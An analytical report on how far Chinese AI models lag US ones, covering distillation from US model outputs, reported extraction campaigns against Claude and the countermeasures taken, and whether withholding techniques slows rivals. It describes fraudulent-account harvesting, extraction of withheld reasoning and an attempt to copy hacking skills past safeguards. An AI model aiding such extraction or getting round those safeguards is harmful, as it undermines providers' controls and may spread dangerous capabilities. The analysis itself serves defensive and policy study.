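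The most persistent mistake is to treat the latest release as a trend. Ding complained in 2023 that Western observers overestimated China every time a new Chinese model came out. Lee cut his estimate of China's lag by more than half after R1, and Axios declared the US lead gone within days of K3. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) made the change look even larger by using a starting point of "up to five years behind", more than double the longest lag in Ding's or Epoch's data.

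Lee's original range of six to nine months has held up better than any of the later revisions. Since September 2024, the ECI lags behind o1-preview, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex have run from 4.0 to 7.8 months, all within about two months of that range.

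## How copying from US models' outputs affects the measured lags

The lags of four to eight months since late 2024 measure how long Chinese models took to match US models' scores, regardless of the methods their developers used. US companies and agencies say that Chinese labs caught up partly by training on the US models' outputs. If so, the lags are shorter than they would have been without those outputs, and they could lengthen somewhat if US companies cut off access to them.

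### What distillation transfers

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. In the original method, published by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and Q(v) the student's, training minimizes this quantity at each position in the text:

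L = −Σ_v P(v) log Q(v)

A company that buys access to a closed model gets the text but not the full list of probabilities. It knows only which token y the teacher produced, so it minimizes

L = −log Q(y)

Labs train a language model on another model's outputs in the same way as on any other text. Suppose the teacher, the model being copied, gives a 60% probability to one way of continuing a proof and 40% to another. A student model that sees these probabilities can learn the split from one example, while one that sees only text needs many samples of the teacher's answer. Lambert, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, therefore prefers to call the current practice training on synthetic data.

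The simplest data to copy from a US model are its finished answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Transcripts of reasoning or agent work are more useful because they include the steps between the question and the result. A US model can also write training problems or grade the attempts of the model being trained, which gives reinforcement learning a reward for work that no simple rule can check.

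Distillation gives a rival much less than stolen weights would. A thief could run the stolen model at once, with all its abilities, but a distiller gets only the behavior it sampled and still needs its own base model and the chips to train it. It also doesn't get the teacher's training method, so a lab that imitates o1's answers still doesn't know what OpenAI rewarded in training.

US labs routinely use distillation to make small versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. The dispute is about distilling another lab's models without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using their outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

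### The allegations and their numbers

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to the US House committee on China. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in the memo of trying to "free-ride" on US labs' work. According to The News, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' outputs for distillation.

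Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) added much larger numbers.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
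| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, grading of answers |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning transcripts, software engineering, long tasks |
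| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning transcripts |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning transcripts, grading, later hacking skills |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning transcripts |

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which makes the February total for Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, contained 20 billion. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10% to 25% as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

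The amount of usable training data must have been smaller, because Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering, according to Anthropic, and each exchange in a long agent session repeats much of the previous one. Anthropic is the only source for these counts, and it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls on chips. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, partly by matching account data to individual employees, but outsiders can't check that.

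On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of model distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

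The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable 5 and of having access to Nvidia chips subject to US export controls.

### What the companies and Beijing answered

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the base model had trained on web pages, some of which OpenAI's models had written. The reply covers R1 but not DeepSeek's later models.

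DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's 2026 memo. None of the three labs in Anthropic's February report had responded publicly when TechInformed published its article. China's commerce ministry called the September accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. Privately, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, AsiaOne reports.

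### Evidence that could separate copying from independent work

A lab can't train on the outputs of a model it can't yet use, so release dates rule out some claims of copying. Kuaishou opened Kling to Chinese users six months before OpenAI opened Sora, so it can't have trained that version on large numbers of Sora's videos. The attention methods that Chinese labs were first to publish didn't come from another lab's model outputs either.

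The dates also weaken Kratsios's claim about K3. Fable 5 became public on 9 June 2026, only 37 days before Moonshot released K3. K3's training data reportedly stops in early 2026, and nobody could pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in five weeks, so Fable could have influenced only the final stages of training. There was enough time for that. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But the only lab that Anthropic's September report describes as targeting Fable is Z.ai, which gave up. The customer requests that Moonshot allegedly passed to Claude went overwhelmingly to the Opus models. There is therefore stronger evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude than that it trained on Fable.

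OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's chain of thought, which is some evidence that Chinese labs didn't copy its reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without examples from a teacher model, so it didn't need OpenAI's reasoning to match o1 in mathematics, though this doesn't prove that it never used any. Hidden reasoning is weaker evidence of independence for 2026 models, because Anthropic says that several labs extracted reasoning that Claude normally withholds.

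Scores on private tests are harder to interpret. A model that has copied a narrow set of skills should do worse on private tests than on familiar ones, and open models do trail by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Practicing on public benchmarks would produce the same pattern without copying, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 mini shows it too. K3, however, placed second on Artificial Analysis's private office tasks, so if Moonshot did learn agent work from Claude, what it learned carried over to tasks it had never seen.

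The Chinese labs that collected the most exchanges with US models have not had the best models, which suggests that distillation is not the main cause of Chinese progress. Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot between May and July, but Moonshot's K3 ranked above all of Alibaba's Qwen models when it came out. By February MiniMax had collected almost four times as many as Moonshot, but no MiniMax model has been the first from China to match a US leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

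ByteDance comes closest to being a control group. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Neither Anthropic nor the September advisory has accused the company of distillation. ByteDance has led the video rankings and matched GPT-5.1's score on a vision test in 93 days, but it has never been the first Chinese lab to match a US leader on ECI. This record is consistent with the ban having slowed ByteDance modestly. But it is only one company, and it differs from the others in much more than its distillation policy.

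### Experiments on how much it adds

An early experiment suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and crowd workers rated them as competitive with it. But more targeted tests showed that they were less accurate and had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that their training data didn't cover well.

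That finding doesn't settle the question for 2026. By Lambert's estimate, the February haul was at least 1,000 times larger than the study's biggest dataset. Today's base models are also far stronger, and reasoning transcripts contain much more than short answers do. In a DeepSeek experiment, a small Alibaba model gained far more from training on R1's answers and reasoning than from reinforcement learning alone.

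Anthropic ran a more recent test with its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. A student model trained on the teacher's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8% (Xu Chao, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 2026).

In CAISI's tests, the best score of Anthropic's publicly available Opus models rose from 67% to 87% in the year from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8. At that rate, the 8.6-point advantage of full reasoning over summaries equals about five months of progress. Using the odds of solving a problem instead of percentage points also gives about five months. The estimate applies to one coding test and assumes that the lab has no other way to gain those points, such as more reinforcement learning. It also doesn't measure the gain from summaries, which would require the score of a student model trained without a teacher.

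Anthropic's September report also says that distillation can deliver significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It says a distilled model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even if the data contain little about either. Anthropic did not publish the scores behind these statements. If the statements are correct, a distilled model that learns to reason improves well beyond the subjects it copied, contrary to the pattern in the 2023 study.

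### A main cause, a partial one or a minor one

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert sides with the second view. Responding to Anthropic's February report, he wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the Moonshot and MiniMax totals could make a meaningful difference, but that using the data well is a research problem, because teams often find that training on a teacher model's outputs makes the student model worse. His strongest argument is that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, which take most of the computing power to generate and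 can't come from another company's model. He concluded that distillation was not a crucial factor and that its effect would be hard to express as a time gap.

His argument has held up better for computing than for data. DeepSeek's July traffic reached 80 times its February total in two weeks, although some of it came from customer requests that DeepSeek had allegedly passed to Claude. A teacher model can also contribute to reinforcement learning indirectly, by writing problems and grading the student's own attempts, and Anthropic says that Z.ai used Claude for both.

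In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major model in detail, says that distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, is clearly part of K3's story but "clearly nothing close to the whole story." His main reason is that K3 is much larger than earlier Chinese models. Its preliminary ECI score also fell on the existing Chinese trend line, so he sees no need for a special explanation. He puts K3 about six months behind overall, further behind in pretraining and less in post-training, where distilled data helps most. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI and so has little reason to flatter Moonshot, also said that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance.

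The Decoder suggests that copying explains why K3 did so badly on exploits. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain few of them, and K3 could match Claude in programming without learning to attack software. But this conflicts with Anthropic's finding that distilled skill carries over to hacking. K3's weakness was also uneven. It was about five months behind on the simulated company network, the same as its estimated lag on ECI, so only the exploit result is left to explain. Models may simply acquire skills of that depth last.

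Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is a better test of the idea. Anthropic says that before releasing it, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of US models, gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model. Copying may have helped with the skill it targeted, since GLM-5.3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 on Irregular's long hacking scenarios. But the model was still six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch's cyber index.

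### The direction of the bias

Distillation can only make a measured lag shorter. If a Chinese lab would have needed I months to match a US model by itself, and US outputs saved it s months, the measured lag is

L = I − s

Copying a US model's outputs can save a Chinese lab time, so the lag behind any US model the lab could query is a lower limit on how long independent work would have taken. Nobody has measured the time saved for a whole model. The five-month saving in Anthropic's experiment applies to a single coding skill, and the saving for general ability is probably smaller.

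Copying doesn't shorten the measured lag equally on every test. The campaigns focused on agent work, tool use and coding, where Chinese labs look closest to the frontier. The accused labs collected less on research mathematics and expert knowledge, and they lag further there. But reinforcement learning also favors agent work, tool use and coding, so we can't tell from this difference how much is due to copying. In an April memo described by ASIS International, Kratsios similarly wrote that distilled products could appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

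Dropping the implicated models from the lag tables doesn't correct the bias either. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Without Qwen 3.6 Plus, the first model to match GPT-5 is GLM-5.1, a week later. Without Qwen3.7-Max, the lag behind Gemini 3 Pro grows from 182 days to at most 240, when K3 came out. But the US has also accused the companies that made GLM-5.1 and K3, so there is no unaccused group of frontier Chinese models to compare with.

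Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some customers' requests with Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service could in principle be grading Claude, which would distort the score. Anthropic doesn't claim that this happened in any benchmark, and a test on downloaded weights, like CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, avoids the problem.

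Hiding a training method doesn't prevent distillation, because a distiller needs only the model's outputs. A lab that sells access to its best model therefore gives rivals some help even if it publishes nothing. A distilled model can also outperform the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the larger Opus model of the time, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from internal versions of Opus. So a Chinese model that passes a US model on some test may still have learned from it.

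### The 2026 countermeasures

Anthropic has limited what Claude reveals and who can collect it. Claude now summarizes its reasoning before answering, and newer models limit how accounts can reuse earlier reasoning. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and built classifiers that block extraction attempts, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Since 24 September it has charged for certain blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. Xu reports that the company gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away distillers, who were paying customers.

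Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the company's equivalent figure, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The remainder could still be large. A tenth of Alibaba's summer traffic would be 15 million exchanges, about as many as the three labs in the February report had collected combined.

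The US government has mostly warned and advised. The State Department told diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to TechRadar. CISA recommends that companies share information about suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers sent to them, so that the data is less useful for training, according to AFCEA. Those steps work only if most providers take them. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers have already switched to Gemini.

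No change in the lag since then can be attributed to these measures. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 11 days after Anthropic announced its results, and the open-weight lag shrank. That doesn't show that the defenses failed, because Moonshot could have trained on data it had collected earlier. The gap in points had widened again by early December, but new US releases would have widened it even without the defenses. A better test will be a Chinese flagship whose fine-tuning data dates entirely from after October 2026, though its result will be unclear if Gemini has replaced Claude as the teacher.

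## Do withheld techniques take longer to match than published ones?

Withheld techniques have not always taken Chinese labs longer to match than published ones. Researchers had published the design behind Sora before OpenAI showed the model, and a Chinese company demonstrated a rival within four months. OpenAI kept GPT-4's design and training secret, and Chinese labs took at least 14 months to match it. OpenAI never explained how it trained o1-preview either, but Chinese labs matched that model in about four months.

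### Eleven advances, sorted by what rivals knew

In the table, "published" means that a competent lab could have found a workable method in papers when the advance appeared, even if the US developer hadn't written them. The shortest lag is based on the dates and tests most favorable to the Chinese labs, and the longest is based on the strictest.

| Group | Advance | What rivals knew about the method | Shortest lag (months) | Longest lag (months) | Could rivals train on its outputs? |
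|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | GPT-3's design and the tuning method, from earlier papers | 10 | 11 | Yes |
| Published | Sora, Feb 2024 | The diffusion transformer, plus OpenAI's outline | −6 | 4 | Not before December 2024 |
| Published | Gemini 1.5 Pro's million-token window, Feb 2024 | Nothing from Google, but nearly all the methods needed | 1 | 11 | Yes, but of little use |
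| Method withheld | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Scores only | 14 | 18 | Yes |
| Method withheld | Claude's 100,000-token window, May 2023 | Nothing from Anthropic, and few papers | 5 | 6 | Yes, but of little use |
| Method withheld | GPT-4V, Sep 2023 | A few sentences | 4 | 18 | Yes, and one lab did |
| Method withheld | GPT-4o's voice, May 2024 | That one network handles text, images and sound | 4 | 16 | Yes, after the rollout |
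| Method withheld | o1, Sep 2024 | Scores, two graphs and sample reasoning | 2 | 7 | Answers and summaries only |
| Method withheld | o3, Dec 2024 | Scores, and from January 2025 DeepSeek's recipe for R1 | 7 | 13 | Answers and summaries only |
| Method withheld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coding, Feb 2025 | Little about its training | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Model withheld | Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | Scores and test reports | 3 | 8, still open | Hardly, since few had access |

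Some of these ranges depend on the version of the index. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scores within 0.95 points of o3. That counts as a tie under the one-point rule, so the shortest o3 lag is 204 days. The 13-month lag runs from OpenAI's announcement of o3 to the first Chinese model with a higher score.

Judging roughly by the midpoints of the ranges, the three published techniques took an average of about five months to match, and the seven withheld ones took about nine. This excludes Mythos Preview, whose range is still open. The difference fits the rule, but it depends on Sora and GPT-4, the two cases that suggested the rule. Without Sora, the published average rises to about eight months, and without GPT-4, the withheld average falls to about eight.

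The date of an advance matters at least as much as whether its technique was published. Chinese labs took 11 months on average to match the four advances from 2022 and 2023, and six months to match the six from 2024 and 2025. They were still catching up with GPT-3.5 in 2023, so GPT-4's long lag reflects how far behind they started as well as how little OpenAI disclosed. The gap between withheld and published techniques is clearer among the six later advances. The two published ones, though one of them is Sora, took under three months on average, and the four withheld ones took almost eight.

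### Knowing that something works

The usual explanation for o1's short lag is that the model was an existence proof. Research mostly consists of trying ideas that might fail, and rivals can learn from a working result which kinds of ideas are worth pursuing, even if its developer hides every detail.

Suppose a lab has ten ideas for making a model reason better, exactly one of them works, and each takes a month to test. If the lab tests them in random order, it finds the right one after (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 months on average. If a competitor's announcement rules out all but two, the average falls to (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 months. The announcement saves four months without describing the technique. It may save more, because a lab that doesn't know whether any of its ideas work might give up after six failures.

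OpenAI's o1 announcement narrowed the search in this way by naming reinforcement learning and showing that more of it kept helping.

The argument applies equally to GPT-4. Researchers already had scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more training compute, so most labs expected a larger model to be better. GPT-4 confirmed this but gave them little help with building such a model, which was the hard part.

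DeepSeek may have matched o1 quickly because the announcement showed that the result was possible, or because DeepSeek was already close to it independently. Release dates are consistent with both explanations, and only DeepSeek's internal records from the summer of 2024 could show how much the announcement helped.

### Idea, engineering and compute

A lab that wants to match an advance has to find an approach that works, build it, and get enough chips to train the model. If it does these one after another, the lag is

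L = T_idea + T_build + T_compute

and if the stages overlap, the lag is shorter than the sum. "Build" covers everything between knowing the approach and having a working training run, such as collecting data, writing test environments and finding bugs.

The slowest stage differed from case to case. Kuaishou already knew Sora's approach from papers, so it must have spent most of its 112 days on engineering. R1's final training took little compute, so chips weren't the bottleneck, and OpenAI's secrecy can only have delayed the idea and the engineering. For o3, labs mostly had the idea already because DeepSeek had published its R1 recipe, so most of that lag probably came from engineering and compute.

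Other US labs are a useful check because they weren't short of chips. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's models show a similar speedup only in late 2025. The blogger asks whether Anthropic's speedup came from the same reinforcement learning at large scale, about a year later. If so, a rich US rival needed about a year to get the full benefit of o1's method, even though DeepSeek had published a recipe in early 2025, and the delay would be mostly due to engineering. The data are sparse, though, and many people credit Anthropic's speedup to AI coding agents that help its researchers.

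Part of the engineering is work on training data, which labs rarely describe in full. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public model recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on every combination. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek used for V2, and they scored the models on fairly easy tests. If the result holds at full scale, a lab that publishes its architecture but not its data is withholding the more valuable information.

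Secrecy has little effect on the compute stage, since a rival's chip supply depends on money and export controls. But a rival that doesn't know an efficient method needs more chips to reach the same result, and some published methods help large labs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the second point with made-up numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 in a run of 10^25. A Chinese lab with fewer chips could therefore gain less than OpenAI from the same paper.

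### How know-how reaches rivals

Companies' secrets leaked quickly long before AI. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, used data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Mansfield's figures cover only the time rivals took to learn about something, while catch-up lags run until they could do it. A lab that learned o1's method as slowly as 1980s firms learned about their rivals' work would have started building only after a year. Chinese labs had matched both o1-preview and the full o1 by then, so either AI know-how leaks much faster or they mostly worked out the method themselves.

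Delays measured by citations are much longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the most common gap between a paper and the citations to it is 3.3 years for science spreading between US firms and 4.8 years for technology. A firm can use a method long before it cites it, so the absolute numbers are of little use here. But science, where researchers compete to publish first, spread about 50% faster than technology did between the same companies.

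Know-how also spreads through conversation. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes engineers who need specialized knowledge that nobody has published. Working it out alone is slow and expensive, so they ask other engineers, and those most likely to know often work at competing firms.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the closest account for AI in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They note that OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4. In their view, new methods now spread beyond the leading labs mainly through leaks, parallel invention and employees who change jobs. Job changes probably help nearby labs more than those in Beijing or Hangzhou, which would leave Chinese labs more dependent on papers, models' outputs and their own experiments.

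Their main argument concerns what happens after a method spreads. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i spent on compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips provide more operations per dollar (f_h), and better algorithms provide more performance per operation (f_a). Either kind of improvement has two effects. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more labs can afford it. The performance effect increases what a given budget can achieve, so the biggest spender moves ahead again. If everyone gets the same improvements, smaller labs keep reaching the old frontier while the largest one keeps its lead.

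DeepSeek-V2 is a good example of the access effect. It tied GPT-4 after 14 months with about 1/21 of the training compute, equivalent to a 14-fold reduction per year.

Pilz and colleagues describe an exception that fits several of the short lags. When a task has a performance ceiling, the leader can't get much further ahead, and followers narrow the gap. Contest mathematics, which R1 and o1 had both nearly mastered, is one example.

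### What a seven-month lead is worth

A lab that is behind in methods can make up for it with more compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of r each year, a lab m months behind needs r^(m/12) times as much compute to build the same model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate r from the same kind of index as Epoch's. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

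C = k log F + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they use three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. The average is 0.168. Among frontier models, b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. For the most efficient models, whether or not they were the strongest, the factor is about 9.

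At a factor of 6 per year, seven months are equivalent to 6^(7/12) ≈ 2.8 times the compute. The table shows how this result changes with the estimated factor.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis in Ho and colleagues | Value of 4 months | Value of 7 months | Value of 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Llama 2 models only | 1.6× | 2.2× | 5.0× |
| 6-fold | Average of three Llama families | 1.8× | 2.8× | 8.1× |
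| 9-fold | Most efficient models | 2.1× | 3.6× | 13× |
| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 models only | 2.7× | 5.7× | 33× |

The paper's full range runs from no saving to a 50-fold saving per year, so seven months could be equivalent to anything from no extra compute to about ten times as much. The main weakness is the value of k, which comes from only three model families, all from one company, that give different values.

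Catching up may take even less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a level someone has already reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate depends on the starting model, because an efficient model looks like a huge advance when the one before it was wasteful. DeepSeek-V2's 14-fold saving is just below that range.

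Both estimates measure how much compute a follower saves by waiting and then using better methods. If a leader keeps its methods secret, the follower has to rediscover them or use the full amount of compute. In this sense, a secret gives the leader the same advantage as extra chips for as long as it lasts, and the advantage is greatest when rivals are short of chips.

At a factor of 6 a year, the fourfold compute handicap that Liang Wenfeng estimated in 2024 is a lead of about nine months.

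Leaders have good reason to value methods this highly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share of overall progress at perhaps 60% to 80%.

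*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Their capability scores were 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than a year and a half of frontier progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so better methods don't explain the whole difference. But the difference is a good reason why o3 was hard to match, since a rival with an equally good base model could still have been 20 points behind.

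### Why a shorter lag can be the same gap

A one-month lag also represents a larger capability gap than it used to. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues estimate that the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their own scale.

At the old speed of 0.352 units a year, a 14-month lag equals 0.41 units, and at the new speed of 0.689 units a year, a seven-month lag equals 0.40. Both are slightly more than the difference between o1 and GPT-5. Chinese labs have halved their lag since GPT-4, but by this measure they are about as far behind in ability as before. This calculation uses the average trend, and progress comes in jumps, so the gap on any given day can be larger or smaller.

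### Models and methods that nobody outside has used

Every lag in the table starts from a public date. If a US lab holds a model for h_US months after finishing it, and a Chinese lab holds its own for h_CN months, then

true lag = measured lag + h_US − h_CN

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by the end of 2022, so Chinese labs trailed it by at least 16 months, minus any time DeepSeek held V2 before releasing it. Anthropic's employees used a version of Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5. If a Chinese lab held an equal model for 30 days before releasing it, its true lag would be 75 days longer than the gap between the release dates.

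Under this formula, if US labs hold their best models longer before release, for safety or any other reason, the measured lag will shrink even if Chinese labs make no progress.

Recent charts suggest that such models exist now. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses, including one for an unreleased model from that month. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Chinese labs haven't published equivalent charts.

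Outsiders can observe a lab's models more easily than its methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently believes that some of its methods would still help a competitor, though it might believe this even if the competitor already had them.

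Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see what happens inside AI labs. It proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. None of those figures would show how long a new method stays inside the company before a rival finds it.

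### Whether a few months matter

One position is that secrecy gains a lab only a few months. Since September 2024, Chinese labs have matched most leading US models on ECI within four to eight months, so secrecy can't have delayed them longer than that. It probably delayed them much less, since some of that time went into engineering and training that a published paper wouldn't have shortened. If the existence-proof argument is right, a secret loses much of its value when the lab demonstrates the result.

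Others argue that a few months matter a great deal at the current pace of progress. A seven-month lead is equivalent to having nearly three times the compute, and the leader can use that time to start on its next model. For dangerous skills such as hacking, defenders can also use those months to prepare.

Low compute requirements would make labs' secret methods matter even more. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries about what this means for proposals to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal would let labs publish their methods, because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the methods could let people nobody is watching build dangerous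 models. A reply on the same page points out that McCandlish's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

The evidence is too thin to settle which position is right. Ten closed cases with wide ranges can't establish a four-month difference, especially one that disappears without Sora and GPT-4. Chinese labs were also short of chips in every case. If the withheld advances needed the most chips, as GPT-4 did in 2023, the chip shortage caused a delay that looks in the table like an effect of secrecy. Comparing US labs with each other would be cleaner, but Anthropic's possible one-year delay after o1 is a single case with a disputed explanation.

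Labs also choose which techniques to withhold. OpenAI had little to lose by outlining Sora's method because most of it was already public. Labs have more reason to protect methods that took years to develop, and rivals would be slow to copy those even from a full description. The longer lags in the withheld group may therefore reflect how hard the problems were.

The table also has the opposite bias, because it includes only advances that a US lab chose to announce. If a lab uses a method without announcing it, rivals may not know there is anything to look for. If secrecy ever delays rivals by years, it will most likely be in a case like that, which a list of release dates would miss.
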